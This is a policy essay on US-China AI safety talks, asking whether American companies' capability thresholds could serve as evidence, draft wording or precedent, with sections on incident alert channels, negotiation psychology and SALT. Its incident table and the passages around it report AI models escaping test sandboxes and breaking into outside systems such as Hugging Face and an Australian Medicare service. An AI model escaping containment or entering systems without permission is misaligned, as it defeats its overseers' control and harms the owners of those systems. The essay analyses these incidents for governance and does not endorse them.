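The ministry was still recruiting partners in July, so the final benchmark may differ from the plan. TC260 has a draft standard on classifying the security of AI applications, which China Briefing places in a series of Chinese AI rules that began in 2021. The draft starts from the application, as the grading principle largely does. Chinese regulators could add a capability threshold to several of their existing instruments, but they have built those instruments around uses and behaviour.

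### Chen Yixin on Mythos, and the answer to Amodei

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, made the clearest official Chinese reference to particular American models on 13 September 2026. He wrote in a government outlet that advanced US models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and called for stronger AI security in all areas.

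Reuters does not report what Chen based this on. *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, explains that Anthropic had withheld Mythos from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. Chinese testers therefore could not simply have downloaded it, and much of what the public knew about its abilities came from Anthropic. Chen may well have relied on the company's claims, directly or through press coverage, but he runs an intelligence service and could have had other sources.

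Either way, Chen used the models' reported abilities as evidence that China should defend itself better. In the Reuters account, he did not refer to a threshold in either company's framework, ask Chinese developers to follow the same rules, or treat a company's finding as binding. He presented cyber capability as a danger from American models to Chinese systems, whereas American companies describe it mainly as something that criminals or other attackers might misuse.

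A security minister can easily believe that a rival's models are dangerous, since the belief supports his case for more protection. Accepting an American company's finding that one of its models is safe would require more trust, and Chen's article offers no sign that Beijing would do so.

China reacted very differently when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in mid-September for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", a coordinated slowdown in developing the most powerful models. He said this would require cooperation with China. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible and still supported export controls on advanced chips. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance.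 The state newspaper Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War" tactic, according to a Straits Times headline.

Amodei's proposal was closer to a demand for a precedent, in which evidence of danger would oblige developers everywhere to slow down. It was not a capability determination. Beijing rejected the obligation to slow down and objected to the motives it saw behind the proposal. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms because it regards AI as essential to its sovereignty.

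Beijing rejected the slowdown but acknowledged the risks. In the same week, TC260 published new guidance on autonomous agents, cyberattacks by frontier models and self-improving AI. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. His organisation works to promote such common ground, but the framework supports his view on the dangers. It does not support the idea that Chinese developers should slow down, and TC260 describes promoting AI innovation and development as the top priority.

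American officials don't fully accept US companies' warnings either. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, President Trump called fears of human extinction from AI a "hoax". He could consistently dismiss those fears and still take seriously a company's finding that a model can exploit software flaws, which is a much narrower claim. But a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask which company findings the US government itself accepts.

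### Washington's hand in releases

The US government has nonetheless become involved in decisions that the companies' frameworks leave to the companies. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the result works like a licensing system.

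These steps change what a company's determination can lead to. In June, the US government decided whether Anthropic could offer its models at all. The government also asked OpenAI for a narrower release of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the company had already given the model a High cyber rating, with the safeguards that go with it.

None of this proves that officials adopted the companies' thresholds. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials rely on company findings, apply their own thresholds, or decide case by case.

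The US government's involvement gives Beijing reasons both to believe American findings and to distrust them. A government that forces one of its leading companies to withdraw a product acts against its own commercial interests, which suggests that its concern is sincere. But the US government did this through export controls, and TC260 lists export controls by "individual countries" among the security risks to AI because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese official may struggle to separate a finding about danger from a policy meant to keep technology out of China. The same suspicion underlies the broader argument that accepting American findings would let a rival make the rules.

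A developer that expects a frank determination to lead to a forced withdrawal also has a reason to test less thoroughly or word its findings more cautiously. There is no public evidence that a company has done this, but foreign governments that rely on published determinations would have to consider that possibility.

### From Geneva to the Washington summit

The governments' first talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, gave them little basis for further agreement. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* recounts that American officials focused on misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese side criticised US restrictions on its AI industry. Some Americans privately complained that the Chinese delegation was mostly diplomats and general policy officials. A few months later, the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco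 and did not invite China.

Hart, an analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), believes Beijing used the earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States. She would judge any new dialogue by whether China sends technical experts. That test would also be sensible for talks about thresholds, and it should apply to the American delegation too, because a diplomat without technical support cannot tell whether a benchmark score was obtained fairly.

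The two sides did reach one agreement that year, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Mythos appears to have helped restart the talks. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that the model "spooked" US officials into opening a dialogue, and ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* also links Mythos to the return of AI safety to the bilateral agenda. If they are right, the model's reported abilities changed what the two governments were willing to discuss without either having to accept Anthropic's thresholds, and this is the most consequential use of a company's findings so far.

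After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental AI dialogue. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes this as the promised end of a two-year freeze. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the meeting's three most important achievements. ORF Middle East reports that he also said the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead". Scholars at Fudan University (2026) were hopeful about long-term cooperation, but Bessent's reasoning gives China a motive to catch up before it accepts any limits.

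Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced more definite commitments. The governments agreed to hold another exchange in November on the risks and benefits of AI and to establish a channel for AI incidents, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

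The US and Chinese statements use different names for the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has promoted "super intelligence" instead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use his term. The Chinese statement nevertheless used "AI".

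The difference in terms could matter in a written rule, though it may otherwise be harmless because both governments seem to mean the same technology. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" (SI) for AI far more capable than humans, so a channel for SI incidents might exclude every model involved in an incident so far. A channel for AI incidents could include a faulty customer-service chatbot.

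### Why an incident channel needs an alert threshold

An alert threshold is an agreed rule for when one government must notify the other. It depends on what has happened, while a capability threshold depends on what a model can do. A model could reach a capability threshold without causing an incident, and a fairly weak model could cause one if an operator gave it too much access.

Bessent said in November that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel, which incidents it would cover, or how either side should respond to an alert. EconoTimes cites a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article in which Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria, one side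 could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

The table applies three possible rules to what has been reported about three incidents from the summer of 2026, and shows how much depends on the wording.

| Incident | A model escapes its test environment | A model enters an outside system without permission | An American model affects a system in China, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
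| An OpenAI model enters non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service | Unclear | Yes | Not reported |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 gets around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

A rule that covered only damage to the other country would have produced no alerts from these cases. That might suit two governments anxious to protect secrets, but neither would have learned about a kind of failure that could reach its own networks next time. A rule that covered every escape from a test environment would have produced more warnings. But because testers deliberately tempt models to break out, it might also produce so many routine reports that officials could miss a serious one.

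Without a rule on which incidents to report, if Washington hears nothing from Beijing for six months, it cannot tell whether nothing has happened or Chinese officials considered their incidents too minor to report. If either government later discovers an unreported incident, it may suspect concealment even if the other made an honest judgment.

The speed of a warning also matters. If an American model escaped during a test and started probing servers at a Chinese hospital, Chinese defenders would see traffic from American computers and might suspect a state attack. An early message from the US government could identify the model and explain how to block it. If American officials first had to debate whether the event was "serious", the message might arrive after China had responded.

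Open-weight models also complicate the reporting Bessent expects, in which each government reports incidents involving its own models. A British institute tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, and anyone with the weights could have run it elsewhere, so Beijing might learn about an incident only from the press. Hugging Face also used a Chinese model, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, to investigate the intrusion, because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful for the forensic work.

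Company determinations could help establish how urgent an incident alert is. The incident itself would still trigger the duty to notify, but an alert threshold might require faster notice when the model involved has already reached a stated cyber level, since a highly capable model can do more damage before anyone stops it. China would then be using OpenAI's rating as evidence without agreeing that every model with that rating needs the same safeguards.

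China also has official guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, which TC260 issued in September 2025, according to AI Safety in China. They do not explicitly address frontier risks, so they would need additions before the two governments could use them for escaped models. But negotiators could compare their grades with American criteria. A draft that borrowed from both would be easier for Beijing to defend at home than one taken entirely from OpenAI or Anthropic.

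Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement will yield only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models and define thresholds. To warn the other side by telephone, someone must first recognise the event, judge its severity and have the authority to call.

### The Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi met again in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Bessent said the United States expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. The Chinese summary of the planned dialogue had not listed those subjects. Pre-release checks would come closest to the companies' frameworks, because officials would have to decide which models to check, what to look for and what result should delay a release.

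The public results were much vaguer. Thorbecke quotes a single line on AI from China's official account, which called for better communication, prevention of security risks and AI that remains "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed they needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent added that the leaders agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". No published account of the meeting includes an alert threshold, a common capability test or a reference to any company's determination.

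Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could obstruct even these. The two sides could share the conditions of a test or how a model escaped, but not the model's weights or the details of an attack. Chinese institutions already treat American findings as evidence they can use without accepting the author's authority, and they could treat this information the same way.

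The commitments that the leaders have described most clearly do not depend on a model's capability. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons requires a human to make the decision, however capable the available AI is. Bessent's account of Shenzhen, if China confirms it, would extend that approach to other major military actions. Governments can agree on such a rule without settling whether Mythos, GPT-6 Astra or a Chinese model has reached a threshold, but they would have to address that question if "joint guardrails" come to include checks before release.

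## Arguments for and against using US companies' determinations

If the "joint guardrails" that Trump mentioned in Shenzhen eventually include checks before release, officials on both sides will need a written definition of a dangerous model. American companies have already written several, and have named models that reached or may have reached their thresholds. The case against using this material in negotiations has five premises, which don't all apply to the same use of it. A Chinese negotiator might refuse to be bound by an American company's finding but still use it as evidence about a model, as wording for a threshold, or as a precedent for what a developer should do next.

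### Premise 1: The companies have an interest in where the line falls

A company that writes its own threshold can set it so that its next model will pass, or attach conditions that its competitors would struggle to meet. Competition has already changed Anthropic's framework. GovAI notes that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026, and Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. National interest gives US companies a similar incentive, since Anthropic's chief executive has said publicly that democracies should keep as large a lead as possible.

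The best reply is that an interested party can still be right, and that these companies' interests conflict. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers, and each would gain by showing that another's threshold was lax. A company that only wanted to avoid extra safeguards would also set its threshold high and announce nothing, but all three made announcements in 2025 that committed them to such safeguards. Anyone can also judge the wording of a threshold on its merits, whichever company wrote it. For example, it is sensible to ask whether a model can attack a well-defended system without human help.

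US companies have a stake in their own capability determinations, and no state would let a foreign company with such a stake act as judge, so the determinations cannot serve as binding verdicts. They are also weaker as precedents, because each company chose safeguards that it could afford and that suited how it sells models. Their findings can still be used as evidence, though with less weight, and the companies' stake hardly affects whether others can use their wording.

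### Premise 2: A rival cannot check the finding

The leading American models are closed, and the companies keep some of the most important tests secret. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers redactions and external review, including how reviewers are selected and what access they get. But a reviewer who reassures American readers may do little to reassure the Chinese government, particularly if the reviewer cannot disclose the secret parts publicly.

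Chinese testers can still check some of the US companies' findings by sending questions to a released model, as Concordia AI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model gives dangerous help despite the company's filters, the testers have confirmed that it is dangerous. If it gives none, the filters may be hiding the ability, so outside testing can hardly ever confirm that a model is safe. Some abilities also leave evidence outside the company's control. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face could examine its own systems.

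This premise means that a US company's determination cannot serve as a binding verdict. It also weakens the determination as evidence, above all for unreleased models, where a rival has only the company's word. It does not prevent other parties from adopting the wording of the company's capability thresholds. They can also use the determination as a precedent if they phrase it conditionally. For example, two governments could agree that a developer must protect the weights of any model that gives novices serious help with a pathogen, without agreeing that Claude Opus 4 was such a model.

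### Premise 3: The author can rewrite the threshold alone

Anthropic has used this freedom often. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, *Version 3.1* (2026) on 2 April and Version 3.4 on 8 July. A diplomat who began drafting from the February text would have been several versions behind by 8 July. The changelog also lists an earlier revision dated 14 May 2025, the month the company made its first determination.

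The loss of the pause commitment is more serious than the pace of revision. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, whose safety levels "implicitly" required the company to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI laboratories worthless. In an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying the policy might be revised as the company learned more, but never that the commitment depended on other companies adopting the same policy.

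Two governments can avoid most of the problems caused by companies revising their policies if they copy a threshold's text into their own agreement. Later changes to Anthropic's policy, for example, would not change the agreement. The governments would have to update the threshold as the science changed, but that is true of any threshold. Evidence from a company's document also remains usable after a revision if the citation names the version.

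The reply is much weaker as a defense of using the determinations as precedent. If an American official asks China to accept that a developer must halt when its safeguards are inadequate, the Chinese side can point out that Anthropic, a leading American company, promised this and then withdrew the promise because its competitors had not followed. That is a precedent of a kind, but it supports the conclusion that nobody should halt alone. The reply is weaker still as a defense of treating the determinations as binding verdicts, since a party could reverse a verdict's effect by changing the definition behind it.

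### Premise 4: Precautionary determinations record uncertainty

Anthropic and OpenAI began by announcing that they could not rule out a danger, which partly reflects the limits of their tests. Anthropic also concedes that its thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. A Chinese official could fairly object to treating a company's inability to rule out a danger as a finding that the danger exists.

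The objection is largely correct about using the determinations as evidence, though it does not apply to OpenAI's finding on GPT-6 Astra. It fails as an argument against using them as precedent, because a precautionary determination is useful for establishing what a developer should do under uncertainty. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must either show that a model is safe enough or act as though it is not. Two governments could adopt that rule even if they disagreed about every model released so far.

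Such a rule would favor developers that test less. If the duty to add safeguards begins only when a company announces that it cannot rule out the danger, a developer that tests thoroughly and reaches that conclusion must add them, while a developer with an equally capable model that hardly tests does not. The parties would therefore have to treat missing tests as a failure to rule out the danger. This would burden many Chinese developers, since they seldom publish test results, and any American company that preferred to test less.

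The premise also rules out treating a US company's determination as binding, because a company that says "we could not exclude it" has not established whether its model reached the threshold. The premise does not undermine the threshold's wording, since a company can be unsure whether a model has reached a threshold even when the threshold itself is sound.

### Premise 5: Accepting the line concedes power and may freeze a US lead

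GovAI observes that company policies have already served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Chinese officials who accept a company's threshold for one purpose may reasonably expect that it will later appear in trade rules and technical standards, and that American lawyers will have the most experience interpreting it.

The fear that a threshold would freeze one country's lead is harder to assess, because the effect depends on where the threshold is set and what happens when a model reaches it. Suppose the leading country's best model scores 100 on some scale of dangerous capability and the follower's scores 80. The table shows where each country would end up if both kept developing models as far as the rule allowed.

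| Rule | Leader | Follower | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop today | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Both stop when they reach 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Both stop at 90, but models already above it stay in use | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Both stop at 90, and the leader withdraws models above it | 90 | 90 | 0 |

A threshold that no country has reached favours the follower, which can catch up while the leader waits. The danger to China comes from the third rule, which puts the threshold between the two countries' capabilities and lets the leader keep what it has. Using American determinations makes that arrangement more likely, because a company announces that a model has reached a threshold only after building it. OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, while Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro could not complete an autonomous attack on a live target. If the two governments now agreed to halt at OpenAI's Critical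 level and exempted existing models, the United States would keep a capability that China had promised not to acquire.

In reply, an American negotiator could offer to apply the threshold to existing models, or to have it trigger safeguards instead of a halt, as OpenAI does. The first offer would test American sincerity because it would mean withdrawing a commercial product. The second would remove the cap on capabilities but still treat developers unequally, because open-weight developers could not comply unless the rule let them choose their safeguards.

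Of the five premises, this is the strongest against treating US companies' determinations as precedent or binding verdicts, because a badly chosen threshold could have lasting effects on the balance between the two countries. It does not count against using the determinations as evidence, since a Chinese laboratory gives up nothing by citing an American test score. Borrowing the wording of a determination falls between these uses, and is safest when both sides amend the wording before either adopts it.

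### Reactive devaluation

Even a reader who finds all five replies convincing might expect Chinese officials to reject the American thresholds simply because they are American. Psychologists use the term "reactive devaluation" for the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it. In the best-known experiment, from the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked Americans about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The plan was Soviet in origin. On 15 January 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev had proposed nuclear disarmament by the year 2000 (von Hippel, 2026, *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*). The researchers told some people that the plan came from President Reagan, others that it came from neutral analysts, and others that it came from Gorbachev.

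In the commonly reported results, 90% of the Reagan group thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80% of the neutral-analyst group and 44% of the Gorbachev group. The question was whom the plan would benefit, though the percentages are often quoted as approval ratings. Ross later wrote a chapter on the phenomenon, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995).

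*Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same tendency in an ongoing conflict. In the first study, Israeli Jews rated a real plan by their own government less favourably when they believed the Palestinians had written it. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the other side.

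In that second study, Arabs and Jewish "hawks" judged a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government to be relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not. The hawks were reacting against their own government, so distrust of a source can follow political outlook as well as nationality. An American security official who distrusts Anthropic might discount its findings almost as heavily as a Chinese official would.

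In a third study, Maoz and colleagues tested whether people also interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who made it. This matters for thresholds because terms like "meaningful uplift" are so open to interpretation. A Chinese official who read that term in an American draft might assume that the Americans would interpret it strictly for Chinese models and leniently for their own. Stating a baseline and naming a test leaves less room for that suspicion.

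Discounting an adversary's offer can be reasonable, because if the other side has studied a plan closely and likes it, that is some evidence that the plan serves its interests. The experiments show a bias most clearly when people reject something their own side actually wrote, as the Israeli participants did.

### Whether negotiators react like the public

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary people who had nothing to negotiate and no staff to advise them. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 effects from experiments run on both political elites and the public. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that after correction for multiple testing, only 19 of these effects, or 11.7%, differed significantly between the two groups. On that basis, experiments on the public would be a fair guide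 to how ministers behave.

Guntermann and Lenz's replication makes the inference less secure. They set aside 23 effects, such as placebo tests and questions with no political content, and found that only 28 of the remaining 139 were significant among the public. Elites and the public may therefore look alike in many experiments simply because neither group responded. In 43% of the 28 significant cases, elites differed significantly from the public. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting the clearest reactions in one group makes weaker reactions likely in the other, and the sample is small. Guntermann and Lenz conclude only that researchers need more experiments that demonstrably influence their subjects.

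Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that many officials in Washington dismissed Gorbachev's plan as propaganda. But Reagan welcomed it, the government debated it seriously and consulted allies, and the proposal helped lead to the Reykjavik summit that October. Officials were prone to the same suspicion as the public, but they had months to examine the plan and a president who wanted an agreement. Lay studies are a reasonable guide to a delegation's first reaction and to what voters or party colleagues will say about a deal, but a poor guide to where a long negotiation will end.

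The 1980s survey also suggests that attributing a proposal to a neutral source can make it more acceptable. The share of respondents who thought the plan fair or favourable was 36 points higher when it was attributed to neutral analysts than when it was attributed to Gorbachev, and 46 points higher when it was attributed to Reagan. An American threshold might gain support in the same way if an international panel of scientists restated it, and Chinese regulators have already used foreign findings under the label "industry reports". Relabelling works best for evidence and wording, because with a precedent or a verdict the other side will want to know who first made the decision.

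### Focal points

The main positive argument for using American thresholds draws on *The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Schelling (1980, first published in 1960). Schelling considered bargains in which both sides would prefer many possible outcomes to no agreement. Each side would concede if it had to and knows that the other would too, so neither has an obvious reason to stop at one outcome over the next. They settle when their expectations meet at a focal point, an outcome that stands out, perhaps because it is simple or has a precedent. In an informal experiment, Schelling asked 40 people to divide $100 with a partner without communicating. If their claims came to more than $100, both would get nothing. Thirty-six people claimed $50.

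A focal point need not be fair. In another of the experiments, two players had to pick the same one of five letters to win anything, and the letters paid them different amounts. One player proposed R, the letter that paid them most, just before the organiser forbade further communication. Most of the players who received this proposal also chose R because no other had been made. Schelling remarks that players who need a signal cannot be choosy about its source.

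By publishing their capability determinations, US companies have in effect made a first offer, which others could accept without believing that the companies drew the line in the best place. Schelling suggests that fact-finding reports influence bargaining less through their facts than by offering a specific proposal where none existed. For example, governments could have used many different formulas to set their contributions to the United Nations relief agency UNRRA. They settled on 1% of gross national product, which was the roundest number available and the one the United States preferred.

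Schelling argued that limits people reach without full communication have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. The armies of the Second World War could observe a rule of "no gas" far more easily than a rule of "some gas", which would have raised questions about how much and against whom. By this standard, "significant uplift" is a poor focal point, because uplift is a matter of degree. An attack on a well-defended system without human help is a better one, because a person either took part or didn't. OpenAI's Critical cyber level comes closer to meeting this standard than any of the biological thresholds.

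Too many signals can also obscure a focal point. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to split a $25 tax without communicating, and most paid in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split. American companies have created similar confusion by giving the same label to different dangers and revising their thresholds every few months. A focal point for biological risk would be clearer if the companies first agreed on one among themselves.

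### How well focal points work when interests conflict

Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs of players choose between two options, one of which had a more conspicuous label. According to the review *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), two players picked at random would have chosen the same option 64% of the time when both options paid each player $5. The rate fell to 38% when one player received $5.10 and the other $5, with the option determining which player got more. China and the United States have far more than ten cents at stake in where a threshold lies.

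Communication can restore coordination, but it favors the sender when only one side can speak. In a game covered by the same review, players reached the outcome that one of them preferred in 19% of cases. When only that player could send a message, even a non-binding one, the figure rose to 96%. American companies have been in a similar position because Chinese developers have announced so few findings of their own. They would lose that advantage as soon as a Chinese delegation made a counterproposal.

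A 2014 experiment came closer to a negotiation. Two players had 90 seconds to claim discs on a board, each worth money. Each could see the other's claims, and neither earned anything if they still claimed the same disc at the end. The rules didn't depend on where the discs were, but players might treat the nearest ones as their own. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) reports mixed results. Many pairs held out until one player gave way just before the deadline. In one lopsided layout, the player nearer the more valuable discs earned 10% more on average over 72 matches. Isoni and colleagues conclude that such cues may have only a secondary effect once people can make offers and counteroffers. Players cared more about claiming all the available money and about equal shares.

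If diplomats behave similarly, the two sides will agree on an American threshold only where both already find the terms roughly equal. Having the threshold can save them from devising their own, but it is unlikely to persuade either side to accept a bad one. This is a reason to use the thresholds as draft wording, but it gives little support to anything more binding.

### Whether there is another candidate

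Schelling thought people could defend a focal point by asking, "If not here, where?" One argument for using US companies' determinations is that several of the alternatives don't provide a clear shared reference point. The Seoul commitments leave each company to set its own thresholds, and China's official governance framework grades risks without naming a capability level at which a developer must act.

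The Shanghai framework is a serious alternative to the US companies' thresholds, and its exact scores may be easier to coordinate on than the companies' written descriptions. But the US thresholds have led at least one developer to restrict a product, which the Shanghai framework has not. They have also influenced law in Europe, which neither Washington nor Beijing controls. This makes them the leading candidates for shared reference points, though a Chinese delegation that wanted to avoid an American text could credibly propose the Shanghai thresholds for the dangers they cover.

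Having two candidates may help, because a text that combined them would belong to neither side. For example, it could use American wording to describe the harm and the attacker, and include question sets from Shanghai in the test. The combined text would lose some of the simplicity that makes a focal point attractive, but each government could tell its critics that the other had made concessions.

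### What it costs to call one's own model dangerous

The last argument in favour is that a company acts against its own interests when it declares its model dangerous, so others have reason to believe it. Such a finding can lead to extra security, blocked customers and a delayed release, and it may attract the attention of a government that has already forced Anthropic to withdraw models. A finding that a model is safe has none of these consequences, so a rival should give it less weight than an American company's finding that its model is dangerous.

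But a company that announces an AI too powerful for ordinary release also shows investors and customers that it leads the field, and may gain a reputation for responsibility. Suppose, for example, that half of all borderline models are dangerous and that companies announce a danger for 90% of those. If they also announce one for 20% of the harmless models, an announcement is right about 82% of the time (0.45 ÷ 0.55). If the publicity tempts them to announce one for 60% of the harmless models, an announcement is right only 60% of the time (0.45 ÷ 0.75), little better than the 50% a rival would have assumed before any announcement.

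Companies' findings that their models have dangerous biological capabilities are harder to dismiss as advertising than their cyber findings. Businesses will pay for a model that finds flaws in software, since they can use it to repair their own. Hardly anyone will pay for a model that helps novices culture a pathogen, although the underlying scientific skill has commercial uses. However, the biological findings of 2025 were the least certain, and the firmest finding, on GPT-6 Astra, concerns an ability that customers want.

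The sacrifices a company makes after an announcement are a better guide than the announcement itself. Anthropic's security controls and its decision to keep Mythos from the public both cost money, even if the company welcomed the publicity. Chinese analysts could weigh such measures without trusting the company's motives, and American analysts could do the same with Moonshot's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

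Even a truly costly signal may not persuade the people who most need reassurance. *Price of Peace*, a study based on two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, found that the Americans most likely to change their minds in response to costly signals were those who least needed reassurance, and that the signals polarized opinion further. A safeguard that cost Anthropic a great deal might likewise impress Chinese scientists who already favour cooperation but not security officials. Those officials are more likely to respond to a result that their own testers can reproduce.

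## Arms control cases in which rivals accepted one side's technical lines

For most of the 1970s, Soviet diplomats used American figures to negotiate over their own country's nuclear missiles. In 1988 the Soviet Union let American scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions at the test site, after years of argument about what American seismographs had recorded. In 2002 China issued its own version of missile export rules that seven other governments had drawn up without it. In each case, the figure, measurement or limit came mainly from the other side, as a US company's capability determination would for a Chinese negotiator. Acceptance took between five and sixteen years and was only partial in each case.

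### SALT: American figures for Soviet missiles

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first agreements to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The first round ran from November 1969 to May 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. At the opening in Helsinki, the chief US delegate, Gerard Smith, described the American nuclear force in detail, including 1,054 land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 656 missiles on submarines. Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* reported that the Soviet delegates had seemed eager for the Americans to take their turn, and were probably taken aback by how much the Americans disclosed.

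The Soviet diplomats could hardly have replied in kind, because their own military withheld information about Soviet weapons from them. *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Allison, 1974) recounts that Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation, became confused about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile. The SS-9 was far larger, and Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov corrected him. Ogarkov then asked an American delegate to stop discussing Soviet hardware in such detail, since such matters "need not concern our civilian colleagues".

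Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the SALT II talks, told a 1994 reunion of negotiators that the Soviet side always waited for an American figure and then accepted, refused or adjusted it, so that "all the numbers were American" (transcript in Savranskaya and Welch 1994, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*). In a passage published by the National Security Archive, he recalled using only the Western name "Backfire" for a Soviet bomber, even in telegrams to Moscow, because the Russian name was secret.

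Dobrynin overstated the case. At the same reunion, Nikolai Detinov, who had worked on the Soviet position in Moscow, recalled that his side had prepared a proposal to lower the overall ceiling from 2,400 launchers to 2,250. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had also signed a document in May 1972 that gave a number for Soviet forces. It was a protocol to the Interim Agreement, the part of SALT I on offensive missiles. The text, which the National Academies reproduce, gives a starting level of 740 submarine missile launchers for the Soviet Union and 656 for the United States.

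Article I of the Interim Agreement, as given in *1972 SALT I* (1972), commits both sides not to start building additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but does not state how many either side had. The usual figures, 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet ones, appear in summaries such as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. A freeze needs no agreed total, because each side only has to check that the other digs no new silos. Submarine launchers did need an agreed starting count, because each side could add some by retiring older missiles, up to a total of 950 for the Soviet Union and 710 for the United States.

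The Soviet Union could tolerate the American figures because its generals knew the true ones and could tell whether an estimate would hurt them. By staying silent, they avoided confirming any figure. The United States could count Soviet silos by satellite, so it could accept that silence.

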